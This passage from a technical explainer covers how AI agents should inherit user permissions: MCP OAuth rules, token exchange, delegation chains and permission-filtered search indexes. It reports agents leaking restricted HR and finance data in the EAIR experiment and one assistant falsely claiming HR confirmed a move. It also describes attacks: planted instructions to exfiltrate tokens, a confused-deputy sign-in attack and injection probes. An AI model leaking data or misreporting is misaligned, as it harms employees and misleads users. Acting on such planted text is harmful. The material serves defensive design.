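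4. The client sends the token with every request, and the server must check that the authorisation server issued it for use there.

The client should request only the OAuth scopes it needs. If a later operation requires more, the server lists them, and the client should request a new token with those scopes plus all the ones it requested before, so that Ana doesn't lose a permission another operation still needs. As a result, the agent's permissions only grow as it works, unless the software starts the next task with a fresh token.

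Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that, from the July version, when an authorisation server includes its own name in the sign-in response, the client must compare it with the name it expected. This helps protect against an attacker who runs one authorisation server and tries to collect codes issued by another. Servers must also mark the contents of a resource as "public" or "private", which controls whether shared caches may store them. If a server wrongly marked the incident report as public, a shared cache could give Carl the copy it had fetched for Ana.

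### The rule against passing tokens through

An MCP server often has to call another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the client. If Ana's agent calls an MCP server that reads from the document store, that server needs a separate token from the store's authorisation server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the risks of a server that forwards tokens without checking them. Someone with a stolen token can get data through the server. The data store's log may attribute the request to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can reach the rest.

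The rule does not specify how the server should get the second token. *OAuth in MCP*, a May 2026 post on the software blog tianpan.co, pointed out that the specification left this to developers and that companies were improvising. Token exchange would be a natural solution, in which the MCP server presents Ana's token and requests one that works at the store.

A developer in a hurry might instead let the MCP server check Ana's token and then read the store with its own service account. The server would not pass any token through, but it could still return the memo to Ana. The specification requires servers to ensure that no data reaches unauthorised parties, but an MCP client cannot check this because it receives only the server's reply. A company therefore needs to know which credential each MCP server uses for the services behind it, as well as how the agent signs in.

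*Security Best Practices* also describes a confused deputy problem that can occur during sign-in. Suppose an MCP server uses one fixed identity for all its clients when it connects to an outside service. Ana approves the connection once, and the outside service stores a cookie in her browser to record her approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and sends Ana a link that starts another sign-in. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the MCP server sends the resulting code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can act as Ana. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask Ana to approve each client separately and must send codes only to the exact address that the client registered.

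### One sign-in for many applications

Ana's documents may be in a wiki, a chat service and a project tracker run by different companies. Under ordinary OAuth she has to connect the agent to each of them, and her employer's identity provider, the system she uses to sign in at work, has no record of those connections. The identity-assertion grant lets the identity provider approve them centrally. Parecki and colleagues describe four steps:

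1. Ana signs in through the identity provider, and the agent's software receives proof of her identity.
2. The software sends that proof back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the wiki's authorisation server. The identity provider applies the company's policy and may allow fewer OAuth scopes than the software asked for.
3. The software presents the grant to the wiki's authorisation server, which decides whether to accept it and issues its own access token.
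4. The software uses that token to call the wiki.

Ana doesn't see a separate approval page for the wiki. The grant works only at the authorisation server it names, so the agent needs a separate grant for the project tracker. Each application must also match the person named in the grant to the right local account. If an application matched Ana to Ben's account, every later permission check there would use Ben's permissions.

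The grant is still a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Version 04, dated 21 May 2026, was set to expire on 22 November 2026. The grant builds on a more general specification, on which the IETF (2026) accepted final comments until 11 May.

Companies are already adopting the grant before the standard is final. Model Context Protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension uses the grant, and the extension's announcement describes it as stable. The announcement lists Okta as the first identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and services such as Asana, Figma and Linear. Okta (2026) reports that on 18 June Anthropic announced Okta as a featured identity provider for its beta programme. According to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, Datadog, Notion and Slack joined when the feature became generally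 available on Claude. Atlassian described its support as a private beta in which it still issues its own tokens after checking the identity provider's assertion.

The draft does not yet provide full delegation. A request may include an actor token, but Parecki and colleagues leave open how the identity provider should check it and whether the grant should name the actor. The grant does name the client application, but they say this is no substitute for the actor's identity. An application may run several agents, so its name alone would not identify which agent had read a wiki page.

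Standards writers are working on this. According to the editors' summary in IETF's *I-D Action* (2026), the previous version removed wording that discouraged actor tokens. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) proposes a consistent way to name the acting agent in different kinds of token.

Central approval also makes least privilege harder to maintain. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* reports connecting 2,000 employees through Okta with no extra steps for them. This is convenient, but an agent may then be able to search every approved application from an employee's first day, including many the employee will never ask it about.

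### OAuth scopes that cover every file

A requester-scoped token often grants much more access than the question requires. If a service's only OAuth scope is "files:read", Ana can let the agent read either every file she can open or none of them. Zhou and Zhang describe the OAuth scopes in MCP as coarse-grained, and Ibrahim and Li want agents to have limits such as permission to edit proposals but not budgets.

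Parecki and colleagues allow requests to include structured authorisation details, which can specify more than a short string can. A document store could define a detail that permits reading only in the launch folder, but it would also have to enforce that limit. A person or system must still choose the folder, which is part of limiting an agent to what one task needs.

### Sources with only an organisation-wide key

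Token exchange does not help with a data source that issues one key for the whole organisation and has no way to name a user. A company can put a connector in front of such a source. This program holds the key and checks each document's ACL before returning the document. Like Hardy's compiler, the connector has wide authority, and only its own code prevents misuse. It needs the source's ACLs and a reliable match between Ana's company login and her account at the source. If the source does not expose its ACLs, the cautious choice is to limit the agent to material that every requester may read, or to leave the source out.

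### Scheduled jobs

Suppose the agent posts a summary of launch risks in the channel every Monday at 6 a.m. Nobody is asking for anything at that time, so there is no requester whose permissions could apply.

If Ben set up the job, the software could keep a refresh token for him, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues mention issuing one when the user is absent. The July version of MCP explains how clients can ask for refresh tokens, and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, links them to long-running agent work. Under the identity-assertion draft, the identity provider should look up the person's current details when it receives a refresh token, so a change in Ben's role would affect the next run.

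The job would read with Ben's permissions and post where Ana and Carl can see the result. The reorganisation memo would pass the check every Monday. When Ben leaves the company, the job might stop working, or it might keep running if nobody cancels his token.

Giving the job its own identity is usually safer. OAuth supports this through "client credentials", which let a program act on its own behalf. An administrator can then list the documents the job may read, in this case perhaps only the launch plan. This is a service account too, but with a short allowlist instead of access to everything. Someone still has to be responsible for the list and remove documents the job no longer needs.

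### Stolen tokens and the Salesloft Drift incident

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy records from the Salesforce systems of many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's chat assistant, which customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers searched the records for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens more than a week after the attack began.

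Customers had already approved Drift's access to their Salesforce accounts, so the attackers did not have to break into each one. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns of the same problem with tokens that clients store or servers log, because requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate. Audience restriction would not have helped, because the attackers used the tokens at the service meant to accept them. Binding the tokens to a key might have helped if the attackers could not also get the key from Drift's systems. Narrower OAuth scopes would have reduced the data they could copy.

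Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen access token. A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token and 12 hours for a 24-hour token. Developers have to check the lifetime of every token in the process. In Parecki and colleagues' examples, the identity provider's grant lasts five minutes, but one of the access tokens obtained with such a grant lasts 24 hours.

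Giving access tokens a short lifetime protects much less if the thief also has the refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens until someone revokes it. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as programs on a user's computer, MCP requires authorisation servers to replace the refresh token each time it is used. If both the thief and the real client try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the theft.

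### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A language model can use a token without seeing it. If the token is in the context, an attacker can plant an instruction for the model to include it in an answer or send it to an outside address. A credential broker avoids this by keeping the token in a separate program. The agent requests the incident report from the broker, which adds Ana's token, calls the document store and returns only the text.

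Zhou and Zhang describe two designs of this kind. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without showing the agent any reusable credentials. In SUDP, the user approves a precise description of one operation. A separate custodian, which holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself. SUDP gives the user tighter control, but approving every document separately would be tedious for a question like Ana's.

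The broker must take the requester's identity from a verified sign-in, never from text the model writes. Otherwise an instruction in the launch plan could make the model put Ben's name in the request, and the broker would fetch the memo with his token. The Model Context Protocol's guidance on stored data similarly recommends that a server file each user's data under an identity taken from the verified token and refuse to give that data to anyone else.

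A broker keeps the credential secret, but it still carries out any request the credential allows, including one prompted by planted text. It also holds many people's credentials in one place, as Drift held tokens for many companies, which makes it an attractive target. The broker should therefore encrypt stored refresh tokens, use access tokens that last only minutes, and let administrators revoke everything at once.

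## Passing the requester's permissions from one agent to another

A requester-scoped token limits what Ana's agent can read, but the agent may also ask another agent for help. Suppose human resources (HR) runs an agent that answers staffing questions and can read all the department's documents. The document store denies Ana's agent access to the reorganisation memo, so her agent asks the HR agent whether the team repairing the database will be available until the launch. The HR agent opens the memo with its own credential and replies that the company is about to dissolve the team. Ana's agent includes this in its answer.

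The permission check passed because the store found the HR agent in the memo's ACL. Nothing in the request mentioned Ana. The HR agent acted as a confused deputy, although no one had attacked it. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for agents that pass work to one another, distinguishes the goal an agent hands over from the limits on the user's authorisation, and Ana's agent handed over the goal without the limits.

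### The EAIR delegation experiment

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated company. An employee asks an ordinary planning question that does not request private data. The employee's assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist can retrieve the full record on the relevant colleague, project or incident. It replies in free text, and the assistant relays the answer.

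Each record had four restricted fields containing unique marker strings, which made exact copying easy to detect. The researchers also kept the prompts free of words that would reveal the purpose of the test.

The chosen configuration was prone to leaks. The handoff did not include the requester's identity or permissions, and the specialist's tool returned every field. The specialist's instructions described the assistant as a trusted colleague and encouraged complete answers, and the restricted fields were relevant to the question. But the specialist also had a tool for sending a question back to the assistant, and the system's reply always included the requester's verified identity and a list of the fields that person could see.

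Ten models each did nine runs, three in each department. Restricted information reached the requester in 70 of the 90 runs, or 78%.

| Model | Runs with a disclosure, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.20 Reasoning, Kimi K2.6 | 8 each |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 397B, Mistral Large 3 | 9 each |

Llama's low count does not necessarily mean it handled permissions well. In one of its runs without a leak, the specialist's reply arrived as a meaningless fragment, and the assistant falsely told the employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team.

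The models disclosed some restricted fields much more often than others. None of the 30 HR answers included pay, but 21 included performance ratings, and 21 revealed whether the colleague was on a performance plan or watch list. Each restricted finance field appeared in 18 to 20 of 30 answers, and the status of a security incident appeared in 27. The models apparently treated salaries as private but did not identify what else this requester was not allowed to see.

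Specialists disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of them. The three exceptions all came from one model in one department.

A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether each answer disclosed a restricted field and had to support its judgement with a quotation. It identified 70 cases. Searching for the marker strings found disclosures in only 32 runs, because the agents often paraphrased, so a filter that looks for exact copies would have missed more than half of these leaks. Searching for a list of telltale phrases found 64 of the 70 cases with no false positives, but missed most disclosures of one finance figure.

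No specialist asked who the requester was or what that person could see. Specialists made eight calls to the question tool across six runs, all after reading the full record, and asked only about business details such as the relevant fiscal year. The system's replies included the requester's permissions anyway, but no specialist used them to limit its answer. The tool's description mentioned only asking the other agent a question, so a tool clearly labelled as a permission check might have worked better. Even so, a company can't rely on an agent to look for permissions it wasn't sent.

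Ma and colleagues could change each of these settings in their simulation, but they report only the leak-prone combination. Their results do not show how much each setting contributed, and 78% is not an estimate for companies in general. The design does show that restricting fields in the specialist's tool would not be enough. With that restriction on, the tool refuses any request without a trusted requester identity, so the specialist could not answer unless the handoff also carried Ana's identity.

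### Adding the requester's permissions to the handoff

Ma and colleagues then used AI agents to diagnose and repair the failure. They started from a run in which an employee named Alex asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Alex could see six fields, including the project's owner and its public budget status. The finance specialist added four more, including a supplier's sealed bid of $2,437,910.

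The fix requires every handoff to contain the requester, the subject of the question, the fields the requester may see, and the question itself. Trusted software takes the requester and subject from the running system and the permitted fields from the company's policy. Ordinary code rejects an incomplete or malformed handoff before the specialist starts. Writing Alex's name and permissions into the question does not satisfy this check.

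In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the requester, and all 20 produced an answer to the task. If p is the true leak rate and the runs are independent, the chance of no leaks in 20 runs is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. That would be much lower than 78%, but too high for a company that answers thousands of questions a day. The bound is also somewhat optimistic, because the runs repeated five tasks four times each.

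All 20 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the original experiment. Some of the improvement may come from the model, and the result may not hold for the models that leaked every time. The measure of success was also lenient because an answer counted if it contained at least one keyword from the task. In one finance run, the check rejected all three of the assistant's handoffs. The assistant then used the public directory to report that the allocation was pending and to name the project's owner. This was useful, but the specialist could properly have provided more.

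The repair also has a model it still depends on. The code checks the handoff, but the specialist can read the whole record and is instructed to return only the permitted fields. Deleting the other fields before the specialist reads the record would be safer. For whole documents, the HR agent could use token exchange to get a token that names Ana, and the store would then deny it access to the memo.

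### Narrowing scope at each hop

An agent's helper may in turn ask another agent, so a system needs a rule for the whole chain. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines scope as four sets: resources R, types of action A, classes of data D and prohibited combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, software outside the models combines the two scopes:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

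The first three sets can only shrink, and the list of prohibitions can only grow. If pᵢ is the agent at position i in the chain, its scope is:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

The chain starts with the person's scope, S(p₀), and S_role is what the agent's own role permits. Suppose Ana's company also has a staff directory that every employee can open:

| Document | Ana | Launch agent's role | Launch agent working for Ana | HR agent's role | HR agent at the end of the chain |
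|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Incident report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Staff directory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reorganisation memo | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Salary table | Yes, by mistake | No | No | Yes | No |

The HR agent can tell Ana who is on the repair team, but not that the company plans to dissolve the team. The rule works only if the HR agent continues Ana's chain. In the EAIR experiment, the specialist in effect started a new chain with its own authority.

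A drawback of strict narrowing is that the HR agent still could not read the memo if Ben asked the launch agent the same question, because the launch agent's role excludes it. A company could add the memo to the launch agent's role, but an attacker who took over that agent while it worked for Ben could then read the memo directly. Alternatively, the authorisation server could combine the requester's permissions with the HR agent's role and leave out the launch agent's reading limits. The server would then need a separate rule for which questions the launch agent may pass on.

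### What Bounded Agents proves

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent could reach, its "blast radius", never grows from one position in the chain to the next. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could cause, and each agent has a budget:

reach(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p)}

reach(pᵢ) ⊆ reach(pᵢ₋₁)

The proof is that R(p) cannot grow along the chain, and neither can the remaining budget, because each agent inherits what the chain has already spent and cannot receive a higher limit. This assumes that trusted software does the accounting correctly and uses the same damage scores throughout. The theorem does not require the reach to shrink, so a chain that passes on everything also satisfies it.

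A second theorem covers harmful combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message. If, for every forbidden outcome, the list X contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires, no permitted sequence can produce any of those outcomes. This assumes that the list stays fixed during a session and that the software checks actions one at a time, even when several agents work in parallel. The full list blocked all 544 simulated attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair.

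The software gave the expected result in all 99 test chains, which had two to eight hops. These tests check the program against its own rules, and nobody has yet verified the proofs by machine. Across 949 test cases, protection lowered the agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

Developers usually have to add such narrowing themselves. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found no built-in limits on delegated authority in three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They also found that MCP's authorisation rules do not narrow permissions as they pass from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software to fill this gap, but anyone can check the toolkits' code.

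### Tracing access back to a person

Ibrahim and Li store users, agents, documents and delegations as a graph, and the system consults the graph on every request. They prove that an agent can open a document only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Some person has permission to open the document.
2. A chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the document.

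The proof assumes that the graph keeps people and agents separate, that its rules contain no loops, and that each chain starts with a person who has the original permission. In practice, every access must also go through the check, and the recorded delegations must be correct. The checks are fast enough for ordinary use, with median times below 7 milliseconds even in a graph with 786,000 relations.

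The theorem guarantees that an authorised person exists, but that person may not be the current requester. If Ana and Ben have both delegated to the same HR agent, Ben's delegation could satisfy all three conditions while the agent is answering Ana. To prevent this, the company could give the agent a separate identity for each requester, or check the requester's own permission as well. Ibrahim and Li also leave a formal treatment of narrowing to future work, so their proof complements Muruaga's but cannot replace it.

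### Revoking access along the chain

If Ana withdraws her permission while the HR agent is still working, exchanged tokens may remain usable until they expire, and each hop can lengthen the delay. If every token lasts five minutes and the launch agent exchanges its token just before it expires, the HR agent's new token expires almost ten minutes after the authorisation server issued the launch agent's. The authorisation server can prevent this added delay by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from.

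Ibrahim and Li's graph avoids the delay because it contains the current delegations. Once someone deletes the link from Ana to the launch agent, the HR agent's next request can't use any access that depended on that link. Dantuluri and Sundi get a similar effect with tokens by sending every tool call through a broker, which rejects a token if anyone has revoked the one above it in the chain.

Revocation is harder when several agents have delegated to the same helper. *VERA* (2026) points out that existing mechanisms do not define exactly what authority the helper should lose when one of those delegations ends. If Ana withdraws, the HR agent should lose what it could do for her but continue working for Ben. Shutting down the whole agent would interrupt Ben's work, while leaving its combined permissions in place could let it continue Ana's task with Ben's permissions. The system therefore has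 to record which chain each permission came from.

A company may also want to restrict a chain before it has grounds to revoke anything. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the most a delegation allows an agent to do from what the agent may do at the moment. For example, if the launch agent starts behaving oddly, the HR agent could stop opening confidential files for it while an administrator investigates.

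*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes helper agents that keep running unseen after the agent that launched them has ended. It recommends passing the stop signal down the chain and checking authorisation again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or retry. Neither measure removes text that a helper has already read. If the HR agent has copied part of the incident report into its notes, the company must find and delete that copy separately.

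## Filtering a search index by permission

A search index is a copy of the company's documents. When Ana's agent opens the incident report with her token, the document store checks the report's ACL. When the agent searches, its results come from chunks that an indexing program stored earlier, usually in a separate database for embeddings (a vector database). The document store isn't involved in the search, so the index needs its own permission check. Yalamarthi and Pappachan note that vector databases do not fully support access rules this detailed, and that enforcing the rules correctly can conflict with finding the best matches quickly.

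A company can filter the index before or during the search, filter the results afterwards, or split the index by role. Each method, if done properly, keeps the reorganisation memo out of Ana's context. They differ in speed, storage, how many permitted documents they miss, and how much they reveal about forbidden ones.

### Approximate search

Comparing a question with every chunk is exact but slow in a large collection, so vector databases usually examine only part of it. A widely used index, HNSW, links each embedding to similar ones to form a graph. A search enters the graph and keeps moving to neighbours closer to the question, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. The maximum length of this list is the beam width, and a wider beam takes longer but misses fewer close matches. Another index, IVFFlat, sorts the embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question.

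Recall measures how much an approximate search misses. For a search restricted by permission, Recall@5 is the share of the five best permitted chunks that the search returns in its five results.

### Where to put the filter

Pre-filtering removes the forbidden chunks and then compares the question with every chunk that remains. Post-filtering runs an ordinary search and then deletes the forbidden chunks from the results. Inline filtering checks each chunk as the search reaches it. *VADER* (Chatzakis, Lu and colleagues, 2027) describes two ways to do this in a graph. The search can pass through forbidden chunks but return only permitted ones, or it can visit only permitted chunks and look two links ahead so that a forbidden neighbour does not block the path.

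Some databases repeat post-filtering until they have enough permitted results. This avoids a short list, but the search stops once it has five results, even if it has missed closer permitted chunks.

Developers disagree about whether post-filtering is acceptable. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) lists it as a mistake, because forbidden data has already reached the application by the time the filter runs. OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation service, calls it the most common approach and requires only that the filter run before the model receives the documents. Whether post-filtering is acceptable depends on how far the company trusts the application. The memo stays out of the model's context either way, but with post-filtering a bug or a careless log entry in the application could expose it.

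### The inflation factor

Post-filtering also works badly for people who may read only a small part of the collection. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measure this with an inflation factor:

λ = ⌈ |index| / |index ∩ readable(r)| ⌉

The numerator is the number of vectors in the index, the denominator is the number that role r may read, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the index holds 50,000 chunks and Ana may read 500 of them. Her inflation factor is 50,000 / 500 = 100. If permission and similarity are unrelated, each result has a 1 in 100 chance of being readable, so an unfiltered top 5 contains 5 / 100 = 0.05 readable chunks on average. In about 95% of searches, the filter would delete all five, leaving the agent nothing to answer from.

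OpenFGA recommends fetching two to three times as many candidates as the agent needs. For Ana, 15 candidates would contain an average of 0.15 chunks she can read. She would need 500 candidates to get five on average, and even then more than 40% of searches would return fewer than five.

Fetching that many is slow. Han and colleagues widen the beam in proportion to λ and estimate the cost of a search in an index of n vectors with beam width w as:

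cost = a log₂ n + b w + c

They fitted a, b and c to measurements on their own machine, using embeddings of 128 numbers. With those values, widening the beam from 100 to 10,000 in Ana's index makes a search take about 77 times as long.

Permission and similarity are usually related, though. Ana mostly asks about engineering and is allowed to read many engineering documents, so more of her closest matches will be readable than this estimate suggests. If she asks about a reorganisation, most of the closest matches will be forbidden. When Chatzakis and colleagues held the permitted share at 1% and varied only this correlation, the number of vectors a search had to examine to reach a recall of 0.9 differed by a factor of up to 30. Any fixed number of candidates will therefore be too small for some questions and larger than necessary for others.

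Pre-filtering is the obvious choice for someone with as narrow a scope as Ana's, because comparing a question with 500 chunks takes very little time. In Han and colleagues' tests, direct comparison was faster than HNSW for groups of up to roughly 3,000 vectors.

A database may not use this method automatically. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used systems. One, pgvector, often ran an approximate search even when an exact one would have found every match in a similar time. Another, Milvus, could switch to exact comparison, which kept its recall more stable when few items passed the filter. Companies should therefore test search quality with accounts that have narrow permissions, because an administrator who can read everything would never notice the problem.

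### The OGX study

Arceo and Narsing tested permission checks on OGX, an open-source server for AI agents, and published the results in May 2026. They varied whether the search checked permissions ("gated") and whether the agent's loop of calling the model and running the tools it requests took place on the client (the user's side) or the server.

Each of the four combinations received 300 authorised queries, 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 injection probes. The injection probes were attempts to override the system's instructions, impersonate a role, exploit a debugging mode or manipulate the context.

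| Agent's loop | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 100% | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
| Server | No | 98% | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

OGX labels every chunk with its tenant when indexing it. The gated search first checks whether the user may search the collection, then filters the chunks. The wording of a question doesn't affect either check, so the injected instructions could not change the outcome. Without gating, the injection probes got data through ordinary relevance search, and they succeeded less often than the plain probes. The user typed every injection probe, so the experiment did not cover instructions hidden in a document that the user is allowed to read.

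The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's collection about 5, and evaluating the policy less than one. The model took three to seven seconds through an outside provider, or about 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own hardware.

Running the loop on the server added about three seconds per answer and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at high load. Streaming the answers, which the test did not do, would make the delay less noticeable.

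Gating on the client also reduced leakage to zero, but only because the client always called the gated search. Someone who altered the client could call the ungated search instead and get the same 100% leakage as before. Running the loop on the server is slower, but it prevents this because the client decides what to ask and cannot change how the search runs. If search is the only concern, a company could probably keep the faster client-side loop and remove the ungated search from the server.

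Arceo and Narsing also measured how the growth of the collection affects post-filtering. They used sqlite-vec, a search tool that cannot apply the filter during the search, and fetched five times as many candidates as they needed.

| Chunks in the index | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Nothing leaked at any size, so a search that found almost nothing would have passed a test that counted only leaks. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search, and report that these keep Recall@5 at 1.000. Their examples include pgvector, but Amanbayev and colleagues' results suggest that supporting such filters does not guarantee good recall.

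Filtering can also improve answers. In Arceo and Narsing's test with artificial embeddings, filtering raised the share of relevant chunks in the top five from 0.200 to 0.433, because other tenants' similar documents no longer took up places.

The study used synthetic documents, only three tenants and a simulated login. Each document belonged to one tenant, and the security guarantee assumes that the document's tenant label is correct and never changes. In Ana's company, groups share documents and permissions change all the time. The zero leakage is good evidence that a correct filter works whatever the user asks, but we can infer little from it about what happens when the permissions in the index are wrong.

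### Splitting the index by role

If tenants share no documents, each can have its own index without using extra storage. Searching one tenant's index then cannot return another tenant's chunks, even if a programmer forgets the filter. Separate indexes are wasteful when documents are shared. Büttcher and Clarke (2005) noted in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* that giving each user a separate index requires indexing the same file once for everyone who may open it.

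In *Honeybee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory separate indexes take, using a million rows of Wikipedia text, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times as much memory as a single shared index. When users could have several roles, a separate index for every combination of roles took 75 to 408 times as much as the shared index.

Their system, HoneyBee, is a compromise that starts with one index and moves roles out of the largest partition into new ones. It chooses the moves that save the most search time per unit of added memory, copies documents that belong in several partitions, and stops at a memory limit. At search time, a table lists the partitions that cover the user's roles, and a filter removes any results the user isn't allowed to see.

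HoneyBee works best when permissions follow a clear structure. With roles arranged like a company hierarchy, it was six times as fast as a shared index with post-filtering and used 1.4 times the memory. With permissions assigned at random, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the memory.

VEDA, which Han and colleagues developed, works with smaller pieces. It first groups chunks into blocks that have exactly the same set of permitted roles. In Ana's company, the incident report would be in a block for engineering and human resources, and the memo in a block for human resources alone. VEDA can then combine blocks in two ways:

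- **Copying** the incident report's block into the index that holds the memo lets Ben search one index instead of two. This uses extra storage, but the index still contains only chunks that human resources may read.
- **Merging** the two blocks into one index uses no extra storage. Ana's searches must then go through an index that contains the memo, which raises her inflation factor and makes a filter necessary.

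VEDA chooses the operations that save the most search time within a storage limit. It first searches the indexes that contain only permitted chunks. It widens the beam in a mixed index only if that index might contain a closer match than those already found. The wider beam was unnecessary in at least two thirds of visits to mixed indexes.

Recalculating the savings after each operation is slow. VEDA took between 77 and 1,339 seconds to plan the layout for a million vectors. A simplified version, EffVEDA, took two to four seconds and produced an index that was nearly as fast to search.

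| System | Storage, compared with one shared index | Average or best speed reported |
|---|---|---|
| HoneyBee | 1.24 times | Up to 13.5 times as fast as a shared index with post-filtering |
| VEDA | 1.1 times | 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee |
| EffVEDA | 1.1 times | 8.5 to 32.6 times as fast as HoneyBee |

Multiplying these figures would be a mistake because Han and colleagues tested HoneyBee with different permissions and data. They also limited it to about 1.1 times the storage of a shared index, which left little room to split the index, and their main tests gave each query only one role.

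Splitting the index has less advantage when people have several roles and can read most of the collection. Han and colleagues send any search that covers more than 80% of the collection to a single filtered index. In Zhong and colleagues' tests with up to nine roles per user, the shared index was about as fast as one index per role. Splitting therefore helps most when the collection is large and most people can read only a small part of it.

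### Copying permissions into the index

Every one of these methods depends on knowing who may read each chunk. Microsoft describes how one project copied this information from SharePoint, its document-sharing system:

1. An administrator gives the indexing program access to selected SharePoint sites, instead of every site in the organisation.
2. The program reads each document and its permissions, including those the document inherits from its folder.
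3. It identifies people and groups by permanent ID numbers, because names and email addresses can change.
4. It stores the IDs of the permitted users and groups with every chunk.
5. When Ana searches, the filter admits only chunks that list her ID or the ID of one of her groups.

Microsoft's sample code stores the group IDs as one comma-separated string, but the filter requires a list, so the code needs correcting before use.

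The index can store a group such as "engineering" and look up Ana's groups when she searches, so a move to another department takes effect as soon as the directory changes. Alternatively, the indexing program can replace the group with its members' IDs. This avoids the lookup, but the program must update every chunk the group may read whenever someone joins or leaves.

Groups may also contain other groups. If a document is open to "product staff", which includes engineering, the system has to work out that Ana belongs to both. Microsoft warns that failing to expand groups can silently expose documents. With a plain allowlist, the more likely result is that Ana cannot find a document she is allowed to read. The danger of exposure arises when a rule excludes a group. If a document is open to everyone except contractors and the system cannot tell that Carl is a contractor, he may be able to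 read it.

The index also copies any mistakes in the original permissions, so all employees can still find the salary table.

### Old permissions and new text

A copied permission can be out of date. Microsoft acknowledges that someone who loses access in SharePoint may still see the document's content through the index until the next indexing run. If the program runs once a day, a revocation reaches the index after 12 hours on average, plus the time the run takes. SharePoint can shorten the delay by notifying the program when permissions change, but regular runs are still useful in case a notification gets lost. Microsoft's customer accepted a limited delay after considering how sensitive its documents were.

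A delay is more serious if the document changes in the meantime. Suppose Ben removes Ana from the incident report's ACL and then adds a paragraph about the reorganisation. If the new paragraph reaches the index before the new ACL does, Ana can read it even though Ben wrote it after removing her access.

Google engineers called this the "new enemy" problem. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the system that stores and evaluates ACLs for hundreds of Google services, including Drive and Calendar. Sohan's *Beware of the New Enemy Problem* quotes *Zanzibar*'s definition, which covers both ignoring the order of ACL updates and applying "old ACLs to new content".

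Zanzibar prevents the problem with a token called a zookie. As ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar* explains, an application checks permission with Zanzibar when it saves new content, and receives a zookie containing the current time. It stores the zookie with the content. When Ana later tries to open the report, the application sends the zookie with her request, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as that time. Because Ben had removed her before the content was saved, Zanzibar denies her access.

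Most indexing programs have no such token and read a document's text and its ACL in separate steps. Reading the text first would protect Ben's new paragraph, because the ACL the program reads afterwards already excludes Ana. But suppose Ben deletes a confidential paragraph and then gives Carl access. The program might read the text before the deletion and the ACL after Carl's addition, and so give Carl the deleted paragraph. A safer method is to read the ACL and version number before and after reading the text, and start again if either has changed.

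### Checking permissions at the source

A live permission check on the final results can catch revocations that have not reached the index. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* describes three ways to combine such checks with a search:

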